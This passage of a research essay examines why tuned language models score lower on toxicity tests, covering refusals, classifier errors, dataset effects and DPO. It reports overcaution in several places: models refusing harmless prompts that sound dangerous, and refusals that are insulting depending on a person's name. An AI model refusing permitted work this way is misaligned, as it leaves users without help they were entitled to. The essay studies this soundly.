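This is not a strict paired comparison, because Llama 1 is an older base model and received only the half-sentence, whereas the chat models also received an instruction to fill in the blank. It still gives a rough idea of how much of the drop refusals could explain. The 7B chat model refused 22 per cent of the time, counting both kinds of refusal. If those refusals had fallen on prompts at random, and the model had otherwise answered like Llama 1, harmful answers would have dropped from 6 per cent to 4.7 per cent. They actually dropped almost to zero, so random refusals would explain only about a fifth of the change. But if the model refused exactly the prompts that Llama 1 had answered harmfully, refusals would explain all of it.

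Paired data can settle this. Let r be the share of prompts that the tuned model refuses. On those prompts, let b₁ be the base model's toxicity rate and t₁ the tuned model's. Let b₂ and t₂ be the same two rates on the prompts that the tuned model answers. The total drop from b to t then splits into two parts:

b − t = r(b₁ − t₁) + (1 − r)(b₂ − t₂)

Part of the measured drop comes from refusals and the rest from more civil writing. Suppose a base model produces toxic text for 100 of 1,000 prompts and its tuned version for 10. The tuned model refuses 200 prompts, including 60 of the 100 that led the base model to toxic text. Refusals then account for 60 of the drop of 90, and milder continuations for the other 30. Comparing the base model's overall rate with the tuned model's rate on answered prompts would be misleading, because the refused prompts are likely to be the nastiest ones.

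Refusals should also have a larger effect in toxicity tests than in ordinary use, because the tests consist largely of prompts with alarming words in them. Touvron and colleagues found that Llama 2-Chat wrongly refused only about 0.05 per cent of the prompts in their helpfulness tests, but a much higher share of 210 prompts that they had written to look dangerous without being so, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack".

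A refusal can itself be offensive. In one of Chehbouni and colleagues' prompts, a parent named Mohammed had just signed their kids up for an unnamed activity. The 70B chat model declined to "suggest activities that may promote harmful or violent behavior". When the parent was called John, the same model wrote about an art class at the community center. The 7B model refused 22 per cent of prompts with Muslim names and 2 per cent of those with White American names. A further 9 per cent of its outputs for Muslim names were harmful refusals, compared with none for White American names.

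Every sentence in such a refusal is polite, so the insult is visible only when someone compares the replies for two different names. Chehbouni and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier that Meta had used for its ToxiGen results, and it rated none of the outputs in their study toxic. If that result covers every output, it includes Llama 1's open insults, one of which said that Esther didn't understand the language because she was a woman and a Jew. A classifier that misses that sentence is a poor measure of both open prejudice and the kind found in polite refusals.

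Human annotators judged 6 per cent of Llama 1's outputs harmful, compared with 3 per cent for the two smaller chat models and 9 per cent for the largest. An insinuating refusal is arguably milder than an open insult, so equal percentages don't represent equal amounts of harm. Most of the annotators were also the researchers, who knew what they were looking for. Even so, the change on stereotypes about social groups is clearly smaller than a fall to 0.00 per cent suggests.

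Chehbouni and colleagues suspect that Llama 2-Chat has overfitted to popular safety tests, doing well on them without having become much safer in general. Jain and colleagues' results are evidence against a strong version of this claim. They published their prompts the year after Meta released the model, so Meta can't have tuned it on that test, and fewer than one prompt in a hundred led the 7B chat model to produce a text that Perspective scored as toxic. The model seems to have learned to avoid openly abusive language in general, even if it kept some of the associations behind such language.

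### Length and variety

A long text has more chances to include something toxic than a short one. If each sentence had an independent 1 per cent chance of being toxic, a five-sentence answer would have a 4.9 per cent chance of containing at least one toxic sentence. A tuned model that stops early could therefore look less toxic than a base model that writes to the length limit.

Jain and colleagues suspected that bloomz-560m, a small multilingual tuned model, had the lowest average toxicity of the multilingual models they compared because its continuations were short and often of poor quality. They averaged 96 characters, compared with 209 for Aya101 and 524 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. In the languages with the most available text, average toxicity rose in the same order, starting from 0.142 for bloomz-560m. But GPT-3.5-Turbo had the lowest EP, meaning it was the least likely to produce a clearly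 toxic continuation. Its EP was slightly below the 0.272 of bloomz-560m and well below Aya101's, so length can't explain the difference between these models on every measure.

Touvron and colleagues noticed something similar in Falcon when people rated its answers for safety. Falcon usually wrote one or two sentences, which made it less likely to produce unsafe content but also less useful. Falcon and the 34B Llama 2-Chat had similar rates of safety violations (3.88 and 4.45 per cent), but Falcon's average rating was much lower. It did much worse in conversations of several turns.

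However, brevity does not explain the largest drops. Llama 2-Chat had the lowest rates in Meta's test, although it often wrote safe answers that were more detailed than those of Meta's human annotators. The Hawkins test limited every model to 50 tokens, and all four tuned models still had lower overall rates than their base versions.

Perspective also ignores everything after the first 501 characters of an answer. If that limit already applied in 2024, Perspective scored only about the first quarter of the longest continuations in Jain and colleagues' test, which were around 2,000 characters. This favours models that start politely. Meta's testers found that the earliest versions of Llama 2-Chat tended to give unsafe answers without comment. Slightly later versions first called the topic inappropriate and then, after "With that said", gave the unsafe content. The testers reported that the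 latest versions no longer did this, but other tuned models may.

Measures that use the worst of several continuations are affected by how much the continuations vary. Suppose a base model's two continuations of a prompt score 0.1 and 0.5, and a tuned model's both score 0.3. The averages are the same, but only the base model's worst score reaches the threshold. Tuning can reduce variety. Touvron and colleagues drew 25 answers to each of 20 prompts and found that RLHF made answers to factual questions much more alike, while answers to creative requests kept more of their variety. The same temperature therefore doesn't guarantee the same randomness before and after tuning.

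Part of a fall in EMT or EP could thus come from continuations becoming more uniform rather than more civil. Greater uniformity can't be the main explanation for Llama 2 7B, because its average toxicity fell by two-thirds in Jain and colleagues' test. Stanford's HELM leaderboard draws five continuations per prompt, at a temperature of 0.9, so its scores aren't comparable with those of Gehman and colleagues, who drew 25.

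### What the classifiers get wrong

A toxicity classifier makes two kinds of mistake, and they distort a paired comparison in opposite directions. Let p be the true share of toxic continuations, s the share of toxic texts that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flags. The measured toxicity rate m is then:

m = sp + f(1 − p)

False alarms make tuning look less effective than it is. Suppose the true rate of toxic texts falls from 10 to 2 per cent, a reduction of 80 per cent. If the classifier catches 80 per cent of toxic texts but also flags 3 per cent of harmless ones, the measured rate falls from 10.7 to 4.5 per cent, a reduction of only 58 per cent, because most of the texts still flagged are harmless. According to earlier research that Jain and colleagues cite, toxicity classifiers are especially prone to false alarms when a text mentions a minority.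 A tuned model that responds to a slur by defending the group may therefore cause more false alarms than a base model that changes the subject.

If tuned models are hostile in less obvious ways, a classifier will miss more of their hostility and the measured drop will be too large. Suppose the true rate falls from 10 to 6 per cent, and the classifier catches 80 per cent of the base model's open insults but only 30 per cent of the tuned model's veiled ones. Ignoring false alarms, the measured rate falls from 8 to 1.8 per cent, a reduction of 78 per cent when the real one is 40 per cent. The harmful refusals of Llama 2-Chat are an example of this problem, though nobody has shown that the effect is this large for open-ended text.

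Other faults matter less when comparing a base model with its tuned version. Jain and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective is biased against German text, and they note that it scores German and Portuguese with separate, single-language models. That makes comparisons between German and English unreliable, but a base model and its tuned version are subject to the same bias if both write in German. Jigsaw has also changed Perspective over the years without announcing new versions, which makes it unreliable to compare a score from 2021 with one from 2024. Jain and colleagues therefore advise researchers to score old texts again instead of copying figures from earlier papers. These changes don't affect the comparison when a team scores both models at the same time.

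One way to check a classifier is to compare it with another. On English text, Jain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between Perspective's scores and Llama Guard's. Squaring this gives 0.61, so a linear fit to one set of scores accounts for about 61 per cent of the variation in the other. Perspective was better at detecting explicit abuse and hate speech, while Llama Guard picked up subtler problems, such as an inappropriate web address that it flagged without seeing the page.

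The correlation makes it unlikely that the drop is a quirk of Perspective alone. It is weaker evidence that either program scores toxicity accurately, since their scores can agree on obvious abuse and obvious politeness while both programs miss a veiled insult. Only human readers can test for that, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that there were too many texts, and the question was too subjective, for people to check the results.

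Meta did use human raters, but to judge safety more broadly. Three people rated each of Llama 2-Chat's answers to about 2,000 prompts written to provoke unsafe behaviour, and the majority decided. The 34B model broke Meta's safety guidelines in 4.45 per cent of cases, while its toxicity rate on ToxiGen was 0.02 per cent. The two figures measure different things, because the guidelines also cover crime and unqualified medical advice. Neither Meta's raters nor Chehbouni and colleagues compared a tuned model with its own base version.

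Perspective closes at the end of 2026, so researchers who use it will need a replacement. They could switch to an open classifier, whose parameters stay the same, or ask a large language model to judge each text. Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *Translate, then Detect*, compared both approaches with human labels in 17 languages and found that conventional classifiers generally did better. They also found that safety-tuned models sometimes refused even to translate toxic text, so refusals could affect the measurement if a chat model is the judge. However, they deliberately excluded machine-written texts, and a classifier that works well on people's angry comments may do worse on a chatbot's smooth prose.

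### A fair paired test

A fair test would give the same prompts to both models and change one thing at a time. Four conditions would separate the effects of tuning, the template and the habit of answering instead of continuing:

| Model | Input | What the comparison with the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Bare prompt | (starting point) |
| Tuned | Bare prompt | Effect of the changed parameters |
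| Tuned | Prompt in the chat template | Effect of the template |
| Tuned | Template plus a request to continue the text | Effect of answering instead of continuing |

The prompts should include ordinary text, toxic text and neutral sentences about social groups, with separate results for each. Some prompts should come in versions that differ only in a name, so that readers can see whether refusals depend on who the sentence is about.

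Researchers should generate several continuations per prompt from each model, at more than one temperature. To control for length, they could score the first 50 tokens of every continuation and then the whole text in sections that fit the classifier's input limit. They should label refusals and other replies that don't continue the prompt, and report how much of the drop comes from each. They should also report average toxicity with EMT and EP, because a loss of variety affects it less.

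Two classifiers with fixed, published parameters would be better than one for scoring. Preferably, one would detect rude language and the other hatred of groups. The researchers should also keep every continuation so that others can rescore them when better classifiers appear.

Finally, people should read a sample of texts from both models, with the prompts in view but without knowing which model wrote which text. The sample needs to include many low-scoring texts, since any hostility the classifier missed would be there. If readers find nothing toxic in 300 randomly chosen low-scoring texts from a model, the true share of toxic texts among all its low-scoring texts is probably below 1 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Reading 300 such texts from each model would take a small team a few days and would show directly whether the classifier misses more toxicity in the tuned model's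 texts than in the base model's.

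## Which part of tuning lowers toxicity?

Developers usually tune a model on thousands of requests with answers, including some requests that call for a refusal, and often then train it on judgements of which answers people prefer. The example answers, the refusals and the preference training could each reduce toxicity, and the pattern of results would differ depending on which one did.

Learning to answer requests might be enough to lower toxicity. A model that answers requests no longer continues a hostile text in the same tone, so almost any instruction dataset should help, even a set of programming exercises. If models instead need examples of safe answers, datasets that include them should work far better than others. If most of the reduction comes from training on preference judgements, toxicity should stay high after instruction tuning and fall only in the next stage.

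In experiments with open models, the content of the example answers has affected toxicity the most. Preference tuning has usually had a smaller effect, and the same tuning has lowered toxicity much more in some base models than in others.

### Twelve datasets, one training recipe

Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, trained separate copies of Llama 1 on twelve public instruction datasets, with the same chat template and training settings each time and no preference tuning. They then gave each model ToxiGen prompts designed to elicit hateful text, 500 for each of 14 social groups, and counted the continuations that a classifier built for ToxiGen flagged as toxic.

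| Instruction data | Source of the answers | Toxic, 7B | Toxic, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 85.4% | 82.6% |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3, a base model | 89.0% | 89.3% |
| Code-Alpaca | davinci-003, an OpenAI model | 84.3% | 92.0% |
| SuperNI | Existing language-processing datasets | 85.3% | 77.3% |
| Dolly | Employees of the company Databricks | 72.1% | 78.9% |
| Flan V2 | Existing language-processing datasets | 77.5% | 61.4% |
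| Alpaca | davinci-003 | 63.2% | 58.1% |
| Baize | ChatGPT in conversation with itself | 77.2% | 41.2% |
| CoT | Existing datasets with written-out reasoning | 63.0% | 43.9% |
| Unnatural Instructions | davinci-002, an OpenAI model | 35.8% | 55.7% |
| Open Assistant | Volunteers | 39.2% | 5.2% |
| ShareGPT | Chats that users shared, mostly with ChatGPT | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 3.9% | 1.2% |

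The base models received the bare prompts, while the tuned models received them in the template with a request to complete them. Differences between base and tuned models may therefore come partly from the prompt format. But all the tuned models ran under the same conditions, so they differ mainly in their training data.

Learning to answer requests does not by itself lower toxicity. Models trained on Code-Alpaca, a set of about 20,000 programming tasks, were roughly as toxic as the base model at 7B and more toxic at 13B. Training on Self-Instruct made both sizes slightly more toxic.

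Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca are the most informative pair of datasets because they contain the same 52,000 requests and differ only in which model wrote the answers. Around 60 per cent of continuations were toxic after tuning on davinci-003's answers, compared with fewer than 4 per cent after tuning on GPT-4's. The rate was lower with GPT-4's answers for all 14 groups and at both model sizes, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

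The contribution of the GPT-4 answers is less clear. Wang and colleagues suspect that models trained on text from OpenAI's chatbots overfit to refusals. They point out that some of these models were less toxic than the chatbots themselves. ChatGPT produced toxic text for 27.7 per cent of the prompts and GPT-4 for 10.6 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for a 13B model trained on Tülu, a mixture of seven datasets that includes ShareGPT and GPT4-Alpaca. But their results do not separate refusals from civil continuations. GPT-4's answers were also more than twice as long as davinci-003's on average, and the model trained on them may have learned to write more carefully in general.

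Another possible explanation is that a model has to become good at answering before its toxicity falls. The three datasets that produced the least toxic models at 13B also produced the best assistants. With GPT-4 as judge, models trained on them beat davinci-003 in 58 to 71 per cent of comparisons, while no model trained on any of the other nine datasets won more than 22 per cent. The 13B model trained on a mixture of four human-written datasets is some evidence against this explanation. It won 35 per cent of comparisons, more than any model trained on one of those nine, yet 76.9 per cent of its continuations were toxic.

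That mixture included Open Assistant, which by itself had lowered the rate to 5.2 per cent. But Open Assistant made up only about a seventh of the mixture, and most of the rest came from Flan V2 and CoT. A large amount of neutral data can apparently dilute the effect of safer examples.

Differences of about ten points between datasets are less reliable. The 7B model trained on Tülu had an overall rate of 10.6 per cent, but half of its toxic continuations came from prompts about Native Americans, where the rate was 75.6 per cent. If the prompts about one group closely resemble each other, 500 of them provide far fewer than 500 independent tests.

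### A few hundred safe answers

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, varied the number of safety examples and kept the rest of the training data the same. They started with 20,000 general requests from a cleaned version of Alpaca and added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, to fine-tune Falcon 7B and two sizes of Llama 1.

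To make the safety examples, the researchers took questions that people had written to provoke harmful replies from one of Anthropic's models. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo turn each question into an instruction and write a safe response, usually a refusal, and they reviewed the responses by hand. One example pairs a request for a guide to burglary with an apology and an offer to help with something legal.

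Tuned without any safety examples, the 7B Llama model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions the researchers checked. Harmfulness scores started to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 examples, between 2 and 5 per cent of the training data, were enough for a large reduction. The model's usefulness hardly changed. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, it scored 77.16 without safety examples and 77.13 with 500 of them.

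This is good evidence that a few examples can change how a model responds to harmful requests, but it does not show that they make its continuations less toxic. A calm guide to burglary, for instance, is harmful but not toxic. The test closest to toxicity used 178 instructions to write hateful claims about social groups, and harmfulness scores fell there too. The study found that a model tuned on general requests was unsafe, but it had no untuned base model for comparison, so it does not show whether that tuning made the model any safer.

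Even the model trained without safety examples usually gave a safe answer when asked whether a hateful claim was true, but it often complied when told to write an argument for the same claim. Its harmful text therefore came at least partly from following instructions too readily, and more training in following instructions would not fix that.

The phrasing of safety examples also mattered in training. Bianchi and colleagues found that models trained on safety examples written as questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on examples written as instructions. This raises some doubt about whether refusal examples would help when a model continues an unfinished sentence from a web page, which is neither a question nor an instruction. A model could refuse to write an insult on request and still finish one that someone else had started.

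Adding more safety examples eventually made the model too cautious. With 2,000 of them, this happened on more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as questions about killing weeds. Such refusals would also lower a toxicity rate.

In the supplement to their study, Bianchi and colleagues also tested Guanaco, a model that other researchers had tuned on part of Open Assistant. They counted 24 unsafe answers out of 50, which is well below 44 and fits the low toxicity that Wang and colleagues found with the same dataset. But Guanaco's prompt also described the assistant as polite, which may have lowered the count.

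The other comparison involved MPT-7B-Chat, whose training data included HH-RLHF, a set of conversations that Anthropic had intended for training reward models. Its answers to malicious instructions averaged 1.65 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 4, against 1.22 for the Llama model with 500 safety examples. MPT often replied that it didn't understand the question instead of refusing. Similar replies are common in HH-RLHF, so the model seems to have learned evasion as well as caution from that data. The two models were built on different base models, though, so the data may not account for the whole gap.

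### How DPO treats a toxic continuation

Instruction tuning makes bad answers less probable only indirectly, by making its example answers more probable, since the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one. Preference tuning methods such as DPO can lower the probability of a bad answer directly.

Suppose that x is a prompt, c is a clean continuation and t is a toxic one, and that a judge preferred c. DPO minimises this loss:

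L = −log σ( β [ log( π(c|x) / π₀(c|x) ) − log( π(t|x) / π₀(t|x) ) ] )

Here π(c|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the clean continuation, and π₀(c|x) is the probability that a frozen copy of the model from before this stage assigns to it. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how much a given change in the probabilities counts, so a larger β makes the loss level off after a smaller change and keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

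For example, the half-sentence "The new neighbours moved in on Saturday, and by Sunday evening" could have the clean continuation "they had met half the street" or the toxic one "everyone on the street hated the filthy pigs". Suppose the frozen model gives these continuations probabilities of 0.02 and 0.04, which are unrealistically high for whole phrases but keep the arithmetic simple. At the start of training, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693.

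If training raises the clean continuation to 0.03 and lowers the toxic one to 0.01, the ratios become 1.5 and 0.25. The difference between their logarithms is 1.79, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.608. The size of each further update depends on σ of the negative margin, so updates shrink as the gap between the two continuations grows.

The DPO loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. If the probability of the clean continuation fell to 0.01 and that of the toxic one to 0.005, the loss would still drop, to 0.626. The lost probability would go to other continuations, which may not be civil. DPO can therefore make one insult rarer without guaranteeing that the model replaces it with the preferred text.

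If the judge had preferred the insult, the same calculation would make the model ruder. If both continuations were polite and the judge chose the more accurate one, the pair would contain no direct information about toxicity. How much DPO reduces toxicity should therefore depend on how many pairs contain a toxic text and how often the judges reject it.

### What preference tuning adds

Jain and colleagues found only a tiny gap in toxicity between instruction-tuned and preference-tuned models (d = 0.02). This is weak evidence that preference tuning adds nothing, because the two groups contain different models. The Tulu 2 models allow a better comparison because their developers released versions from both stages, all built on Llama 2. The figures below are for German, English, Spanish and French prompts.

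| Stage | AT, 7B | EP, 7B | AT, 13B | EP, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.271 | 48.1% | 0.298 | 50.7% |
| Tulu 2, after instruction tuning | 0.087 | 12.0% | 0.135 | 24.4% |
| Tulu 2, after DPO | 0.096 | 9.5% | 0.108 | 14.3% |

Instruction tuning accounts for most of the drop in average toxicity at both model sizes. At 7B, average toxicity fell by two-thirds after instruction tuning, then rose slightly after DPO. At 13B, instruction tuning produced 86 per cent of the total drop.

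DPO had a clearer effect on the worst continuations. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation (EP) fell by a fifth at 7B and by two-fifths at 13B. DPO may remove some of the remaining abuse while leaving ordinary text mostly unchanged, or it may make the ten continuations more alike, which also lowers EP.

The first step in the table includes the switch from bare prompts to the chat template, so instruction tuning may not account for all of that drop. The second step is a cleaner test because both tuned versions used a template.

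Meta's tuning of the same 7B base model reached about the same AT as Tulu 2 after DPO (0.093 against 0.096), but its EP was only 0.7 per cent. Two tuned models with nearly equal averages can therefore differ more than tenfold in how often they produce something clearly toxic. Meta used both RLHF and a lot of safety data, so the comparison can't show which of them made toxic continuations rarer.

The released versions of Apertus 1.5 would make it possible to repeat this comparison on a newer and much larger model.

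### Does the choice of preference method matter?

Jain and colleagues also compared four preference-tuning methods, DPO, PPO, KTO and IPO, on models trained with the same data. PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm that developers commonly use for RLHF. KTO learns from single answers labelled good or bad, so it doesn't need the pairs of answers that DPO uses. IPO uses pairs but replaces DPO's logarithmic loss with a squared one that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers.

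The models came from the Archangel suite, which is based on Llama 1, and from TinyLlama, which has about a billion parameters. Average toxicity differed very little between the methods (Cohen's d below 0.1) at 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Jain and colleagues conclude that the choice of method may matter less than the preference data.

The first half of that conclusion has a weakness. All of these models were still about as toxic as the average base model, so none of the methods seems to have reduced toxicity by much, although the test did not include the models' own base versions. If the preference data contained few useful judgements about toxic text, every method would have failed in the same way. The methods might still differ when the data contain more of these judgements.

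The experiment also can't show that the data matter more than the method, because the researchers kept the data the same. Testing that would require one method and several sets of preferences. The researchers did compare two versions of Gemma 7B, one tuned on human preferences and the other on preferences from an AI model, and found that which did better depended on the language. But different developers tuned the two versions and may have trained them differently in other ways.

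Some indirect evidence still supports their reading. Models tuned with DPO had ATs ranging from about 0.10 for Tulu 2 to 0.30 for TinyLlama, so knowing the method is little help in predicting the AT. The experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Bianchi and colleagues did vary the data while keeping the method fixed, and both groups found large effects. They studied instruction tuning, though, and nobody has shown in the same controlled way that preference data matter as much.

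### What the base model contributes

The same tuning can have very different effects on different base models. Wang and colleagues trained four base models of about 7 billion parameters on their Tülu mixture and measured their toxicity before and after.

| Base model | Toxic, base | Toxic, after the same tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 85.4% | 10.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 77.3% | 39.9% |
| OPT 6.7B | 83.3% | 53.6% |
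| Pythia 6.9B | 82.7% | 56.9% |

The base models had similar toxicity rates, but the rates of the tuned models differed widely. The amount of pretraining doesn't fully explain this. The two Llama models were pretrained on several times as much text as OPT and Pythia, but Llama 2 did worse after tuning than Llama 1, even though it was pretrained on twice as much text.

The kind of pretraining text might matter too. Developers often filter out toxic pages in the hope of getting a safer model. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by adding toxic text instead. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on the same amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25 per cent, and they trained two models on each mixture from different random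 starting points.

More 4chan text made the base models more toxic, at least up to a share of 20 per cent. With 10 per cent, the toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts was 46.1 out of 100, compared with 31.2 for the model trained only on clean text. On ToxiGen, the scores were 49.5 and 41.4. But after tuning, the order reversed:

| 4chan share | ToxiGen, after instruction tuning | RealToxicityPrompts, after instruction tuning | ToxiGen, after DPO | RealToxicityPrompts, after DPO |
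|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

After instruction tuning, the models trained on some 4chan text had toxicity scores only a point or two lower than the clean model's. That difference could be chance, since each test had only 3,000 prompts. After DPO, the gap was much larger. On RealToxicityPrompts, the score of the model trained on 10 per cent 4chan text was less than half the clean model's. It had fallen by 72 per cent from the base version's score, compared with 5 per cent for the clean model.

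Instructing a model to be respectful and avoid toxic content had a similar effect. When Li and colleagues put this instruction before the prompts, the RealToxicityPrompts score of the untuned model with 10 per cent 4chan text fell from 46.1 to 24.8. The clean model's score barely changed on that test, but its ToxiGen score fell from 41.4 to 32.1. The ToxiGen score of the model with 4chan text fell further, from 49.5 to 29.1. Both base models could therefore avoid some toxic text when instructed to, but the effect was larger for the one that had seen more of it.

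Li and colleagues think this is because a model that has seen more toxic text can distinguish it better from other text. In their account, a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of its internal activations. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some of the directions have to overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

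Each v is a unit vector. A value of 0 means the concept is at right angles to all the others, and a value of 1 means it lies on the same line as another concept. If toxicity is entangled with informal speech, for example, training a model to avoid one will also suppress the other.

The researchers first tested this on a toy model with 12 features in a four-dimensional space. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and adding examples of them reduced the difference. The researchers then trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic text from the activations of each attention head, a small component of the network, in Olmo-1B. With 25 per cent 4chan text, the classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average, and more of the heads yielded especially accurate classifiers. That average gain is small next to the difference after DPO, so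 clearer representations may not be the whole explanation.

Instruction tuning lowered the clean Olmo-1B model's score on RealToxicityPrompts by only 10 per cent, whereas it lowered the AT of Llama 2 7B by 68 per cent in the Tulu 2 test, even though Li and colleagues used the Tulu 2 instruction data as the first part of their own. The two tests used different prompts, and Olmo-1B was much smaller than Llama 2 7B and had seen about a hundredth as much text. The stage of tuning that lowers toxicity most may therefore depend on the base model as well as on the tuning data.

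This evidence does not yet justify adding 4chan posts to the training data of a commercial model. The experiment covered one small model and one extreme source of toxic text, and the best share of such text may be different at a larger scale. A base model trained on these posts is also more toxic than one trained on clean text, which matters if the tuning fails or someone removes it.

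## What changes inside the model?

Tuned models copy the tone of a prompt less closely than base models do, especially when the tone is hostile. Jain and colleagues found a correlation between prompt and continuation toxicity of 0.65 for base models, 0.49 for preference-tuned models and 0.44 for instruction-tuned models. On highly toxic prompts, the correlation was only 0.16 for preference-tuned models and 0.18 for instruction-tuned ones, compared with 0.43 and 0.32 on mild prompts. Preference-tuned models therefore have a higher overall correlation than instruction-tuned ones mostly because they match the tone of mild prompts more closely, not because they repeat more abuse.

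A correlation usually shrinks when the scores cover a narrower range, so some of the drop in correlation on toxic prompts would appear in any model. *Aligned Probing* (2025), a study of the outputs and internal activity of more than 20 models, allows a fairer comparison because it splits the prompts the same way for base and tuned models. Its main comparison covers six pairs of models from the OLMo, Llama and Mistral families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models generated 25 continuations for each of about 22,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and the researchers correlated each prompt's score with that of its worst continuation. The figures below are averages over six Perspective attributes, including insult, threat and profanity.

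| | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| EMT, toxic prompts | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| EMT, other prompts | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Correlation with the prompt, toxic prompts | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Correlation with the prompt, other prompts | 0.41 | 0.52 |

After tuning, the correlation fell by more than half on toxic prompts and rose on the others. Tuning therefore did more than halve every score, which would have left the correlations unchanged. Tuned models still follow the tone of a civil prompt but mostly stop following an abusive one. The first OLMo model is an exception. Its tuned version had a lower EMT on toxic prompts (0.42 against 0.58), but the correlation stayed at 0.22.

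Stock replies could produce the same pattern, since a refusal gets a low toxicity score however toxic the prompt was. To check this, the researchers removed continuations containing the tuned models' most frequent five-word phrases, such as those introducing the model as a helpful assistant. Toxicity rose slightly but stayed below the level of the base models. This makes it unlikely that stock replies account for the whole drop, but the check is not conclusive. Stock phrases may be most common after the most toxic prompts, so removing them may leave mostly continuations of less toxic prompts.

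### Toxic directions in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for what causes such a change inside GPT-2 medium, an old base model small enough to examine in detail. They located the parts of the network that promote toxic words, tuned the model with DPO, and compared the network before and after.

GPT-2 medium represents each token as a vector of 1,024 numbers, and each of its 24 layers adds something to that vector. After the last layer, the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token. Every layer includes a feed-forward block with 4,096 neurons, whose combined output is:

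FF(x) = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

Here x is the token's current vector. The key vector kᵢ determines which inputs activate neuron i, and when active, the neuron adds the value vector vᵢ to x. The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers. If vᵢ points in roughly the same direction as the vector for a swear word, activating neuron i makes that word more probable.

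To find such neurons, Lee and colleagues first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier based on a single direction in the model's activations. They used about 560,000 online comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe classified 94 per cent of held-out comments correctly from the activations in the last layer. The researchers then selected the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe and checked which words each one promoted. One in layer 19 promoted obscenities along with "garbage" and "trash", and one in layer 12 promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

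A direction that identifies toxic text may play no part in generating it, so Lee and colleagues also tested whether removing these vectors changed the output. They used 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that are especially likely to lead to toxic text. Subtracting the probe's direction from the last layer reduced the average Perspective score from 0.453 to 0.245. Subtracting only the layer 19 value vector instead reduced it to 0.305. Both changes made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

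The DPO training used 24,576 pairs of continuations to sentences from Wikipedia. In each pair, the preferred continuation was GPT-2's most probable one, and the rejected continuation was a toxic one produced by steering GPT-2 with the toxicity probe. Every pair therefore contrasted toxic text with the model's ordinary output, unlike most pairs in the preference data for a commercial chatbot. After training, the model completed "You are such a piece of" with "work" rather than the original model's obscenity, and the average toxicity score fell to 0.208.

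The weights had hardly changed. Lee and colleagues compared them before and after training by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in exactly the same direction, and found values above 0.99 throughout the network. The toxic value vectors still promoted the same words, but the model activated them less strongly.

Lee and colleagues attribute this to a shift in the vectors that reach the toxic neurons. Let δ be the tuned model's vector minus the original model's vector at the same point in the network. The input to neuron i changes from kᵢ · x to kᵢ · x + kᵢ · δ. Suppose the original input to a toxic neuron is 2 and the shift contributes −2.5. The new input is −0.5, so the neuron's activation falls from about 1.95 to −0.15, even though the neuron itself has not changed.

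The shift δ is the sum of many tiny changes in earlier layers. Most of the value vectors in those layers moved in the opposite direction to δ, but most neurons are inactive at any given moment, and an inactive neuron in GPT-2 has a slightly negative activation. Multiplying the change in a value vector by a negative activation reverses its direction, so these neurons push the token's vector towards δ. Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes are small and widespread because DPO penalises the model for moving far from its starting point.

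They then tried to reverse the effect by making the key vectors ten times as long for the seven neurons whose value vectors were closest to the probe's direction. The tuned model's toxicity score rose from 0.208 to 0.458, almost exactly that of the original GPT-2, and it predicted ordinary text no worse than before.

This is strong evidence that DPO left the components that produce toxic text in place, but weaker evidence that it worked by keeping those particular neurons inactive. Making a toxic neuron ten times as sensitive could make almost any model more toxic, regardless of what had kept it from being toxic before.

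### How much do the toxic neurons explain?

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) tested whether suppressing the toxic neurons in a base model reduces its toxicity as much as DPO does. The team, which included Andrew Lee, the first author of the earlier study, trained GPT-2 medium and three larger base models on the same kind of DPO pairs and recorded the average activation of every feed-forward neuron afterwards. They then set the 256 most toxic neurons in each base model to their post-DPO averages and left the rest of the network unchanged.

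| Model | Score, base | Score, toxic neurons changed | Score, after DPO | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16% |
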